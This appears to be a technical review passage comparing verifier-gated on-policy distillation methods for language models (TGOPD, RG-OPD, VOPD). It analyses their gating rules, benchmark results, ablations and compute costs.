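*Verify Before You Distill*, by the AllSpark Team, uses a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a known result or by running code. The team first tested whether the teacher's confidence could replace the verifier. They had teachers answer 2,400 prompts in each domain ten times and called a prompt reliable if at least seven answers passed. The teacher's confidence separated reliable prompts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics and 0.51 on code, which is no better than guessing. The code prompts ask what a program will output, or which input would produce a given output.

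*Verify Before You Distill* also reports that on prompts where fewer than half of the ten answers passed, the teacher's most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time on code and 61% on mathematics. These figures make confidence look less useful than it is, because at most four of the ten answers to such a prompt were right. An answer picked at random would therefore be wrong at least 60% of the time, and more often if many prompts had no right answer. On mathematics, the most confident answer was probably right more often than a random one. The AUROC on code is stronger evidence against gating by confidence.

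The team's method, TGOPD, decides for each prompt whether the student should learn from the teacher. The teacher attempts the problem three times, and the verifier checks the answers. If at least two are right, the student trains on the teacher's token scores at full strength. Otherwise, training ignores the teacher and uses reinforcement learning from the verifier. Each of the student's four attempts earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the average of the four. If only one attempt is right, training encourages every token in it with a weight of 0.75 and discourages every token in the other three with a weight of 0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the prompt has no effect.

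A teacher whose true success rate on a prompt is $r$ passes two or three of its three attempts with probability

$$3r^2(1-r) + r^3 = 3r^2 - 2r^3$$

| Teacher's true success rate | Chance that the gate opens |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 |

The top row shows the confidently wrong teacher from the sum. Weighting by confidence let through 86% of its signal, while TGOPD would block it about 999 times in 1,000. The gate is less dependable in the middle of the range. On about one prompt in five, it admits a teacher that fails 70% of the time, and on one in ten, it rejects a teacher that succeeds 80% of the time.

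A teacher that can solve a problem alone may still fail after a long stretch of the student's text, as the handover tests showed. In TGOPD, mathematics attempts could run to 16,384 tokens, and the gate doesn't check how well the teacher follows them.

### How much the checked gate gained

The AllSpark Team trained students of 4 and 35 billion parameters, with a separate student for each of mathematics, code and instruction following. Each teacher was its student's base model after reinforcement learning in that domain, so the results apply only indirectly to a small student with a larger teacher. The table gives the average over seven tests, in per cent.

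| Model | 4B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 45.91 | 58.74 |
| Ungated distillation | 54.57 | 62.44 |
| TrOPD | 56.51 | 62.66 |
| TGOPD | 56.67 | 63.53 |
| Teachers | 57.59 | 64.94 |

TGOPD beat ungated distillation by 2.10 points at the smaller size and 1.09 at the larger. Its within-domain average was also higher in all six combinations of domain and size, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the whole gain. At 4 billion parameters, however, a gate that checks answers showed no clear advantage over one that only compares the two models. TGOPD led TrOPD by just 0.16 points, which a change of 1.1 points on any one of the seven tests would erase, and three of those tests used a single answer per question.

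Despite these gains, the teachers outscored every distilled student on average, though they had learned from a verifier alone. When teacher and student are the same size and a verifier exists, the main benefit of distillation is reaching roughly the same result faster.

If TGOPD helps by catching errors that confidence misses, code should have gained most. It did at 35 billion parameters, where code gained 2.25 points and mathematics 0.67. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, ungated distillation raised the larger student's score only from 60.0% to 60.2%, while TGOPD raised it to 64.0%. But at 4 billion parameters, mathematics gained 2.47 points and code 2.00.

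To test how strict the gate should be, the team raised the number of teacher attempts to five and varied how many had to pass. The 4-billion-parameter mathematics student did best on all three contests when three had to pass. On HMMT, it scored 58.0% with that setting, 54.3% without a gate, and 52.0% when all five had to pass. A teacher that succeeds 80% of the time passes all five attempts only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), so the strictest gate discards much good guidance.

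Another experiment separated the effect of the gate from that of the reinforcement learning that replaces the teacher. In a mask-only version, the student skipped the prompts on which the teacher failed. The percentages below are averages over three tests for mathematics and seven for students trained on all three domains together.

| Student and training | No gate | Mask only | Reinforcement learning instead |
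|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
| 35B, mathematics | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
| 4B, all domains | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
| 35B, all domains | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

Blocking the teacher alone produced most or all of the gain when training covered all domains, and about half of the gain for the smaller mathematics student. It made almost no difference for the larger mathematics student (0.07 points), so that student's gain came from the added reinforcement learning.

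Even the mask-only gains don't prove that the teacher's errors harmed the student. Prompts the teacher gets wrong also tend to be hard, and dropping hard prompts could help a student for other reasons. Masking the same number of prompts, chosen either at random or because the student fails them most often, would test this. The rejected prompts weren't all too hard for the student, though. In mathematics, between 79% and 85% of its groups of four attempts on them contained both right and wrong answers.

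### Checking the student's attempts

TGOPD spends extra computation on the teacher's own answers. The student's attempts can provide the same kind of information with less computation, because on-policy training already produces them. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each attempt is correct and compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to its whole text. Its gate, RG-OPD, uses the teacher's signal only if the teacher gives a correct attempt a higher probability than the student does, or an incorrect attempt a lower one.

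| Student's attempt | Teacher finds the text more likely than the student does | Teacher finds it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the group's average | Distil | Skip |
| Otherwise | Skip | Distil |

The gate skips correct solutions that the teacher would discourage and incorrect ones that it would encourage. This is another direct test on a small student, with 1.5 billion parameters to the teacher's 14 billion. With answers limited to about 1,000 tokens, the student trained with the gate averaged 46.9% over six tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following, compared with 44.0% for ordinary distillation and 42.7% before training. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 53.7%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary distillation and 45.6% before training. Distillation lowered the student's score on instruction following, with or without the gate.

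The rule can fail in two ways. First, it checks that the student was wrong, but not that the teacher would do better. Suppose the right answer is 14, the student answers 15, and the teacher gives the highest probability to 12. The teacher then assigns the student's attempt a low probability, and the gate opens. Second, the rule compares each reward with the group's average, so when all of a student's attempts are right, none is above average. As written, the gate then treats them as failures and distils wherever the teacher assigns them a lower probability, which is the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

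The gate also favours training on failures over successes, because a typical attempt, right or wrong, is less likely under the teacher than under the student. This follows from the average of $\log q - \log p$ over the student's text, which is the reverse KL and is never negative. The gate admitted about 90% of tokens at the start and about 70% later. Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't compare the gate with skipping the same share of attempts at random.

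In the AllSpark Team's experiments, RG-OPD beat ungated distillation by 1.72 points with 4-billion-parameter students but trailed it by 0.38 points with 35-billion-parameter students. *DiffGate* (2026) also uses the verifier to choose among the student's attempts, and gives extra teacher guidance on selected failures.

*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of the teacher's signal instead of switching it on or off. The student makes four attempts at each prompt. For each attempt, the method, VOPD, adds up how much more likely the text is under the teacher than under the student's original version. It then computes the correlation $c$ between these totals and the verifier's results, and multiplies the teacher's signal by $1 + 0.25c$.

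Suppose the student's attempts are right, right, wrong and wrong, and the teacher's totals for them are 3, 1, 2 and 0. The correlation is 0.45, and the multiplier is 1.11. If the totals were perfectly negatively correlated with the verifier's results, the multiplier would be 0.75, so the teacher would still keep three-quarters of its usual influence.

Shi and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. With their verifier-based method, the student averaged 53.3% over eight mathematics tests, compared with 50.9% for ordinary distillation and 51.0% when they simply added reinforcement learning from the verifier. But a fixed multiplier of 1.25, which needs no verifier, gave 52.3%, or about 60% of the gain over ordinary distillation. The teacher's preference among the student's attempts correlated positively with correctness on average, but the correlation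 varied widely, and on some prompts the teacher favoured wrong attempts over right ones.

For about 65% of prompts, all four attempts had the same result, which leaves the correlation undefined. VOPD then sets the multiplier to 1.25, so the teacher has its greatest influence on prompts where every attempt failed. VOPD does not test whether the teacher can solve those prompts, as TGOPD would with its three trial answers.

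### Costs and limits

TGOPD's extra answers added little training time because the teacher's GPUs were mostly idle. In one single-domain run with a 4-billion-parameter student, average utilisation of the teacher's dedicated GPUs rose from 9.8% to 78.9% once the teacher also solved problems. In a matched comparison on code with the larger student, each training step took 5.9% longer. A developer who pays for a teacher by the token would have no idle capacity to use and would pay for three full solutions to every prompt. VOPD needs no extra solutions, but it keeps a frozen copy of the original student in memory.

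All methods that check answers need problems with checkable results, which excludes most open-ended writing and advice. The check is weak on yes-or-no questions, because a teacher that guesses at random passes TGOPD's gate half the time. Like any final-answer filter, the gate can also pass a teacher that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. Once the gate opens, the student learns from the teacher's scores on every token.

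The AllSpark Team argue that confidence and entropy can't replace a verifier, and their result on code supports this. But they didn't compare against an entropy gate, and their diagnostic measured the teacher's confidence in its own answers, not its entropy on the student's text. Entropy gates have produced gains in other experiments, though not on every measure. The gate in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* lowered the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 0.74 points on the test where it raised average accuracy most. A fair comparison would train the same student with the same teacher and prompts under an entropy gate, a gate based on checked answers, and a random gate that blocks as much of the signal.
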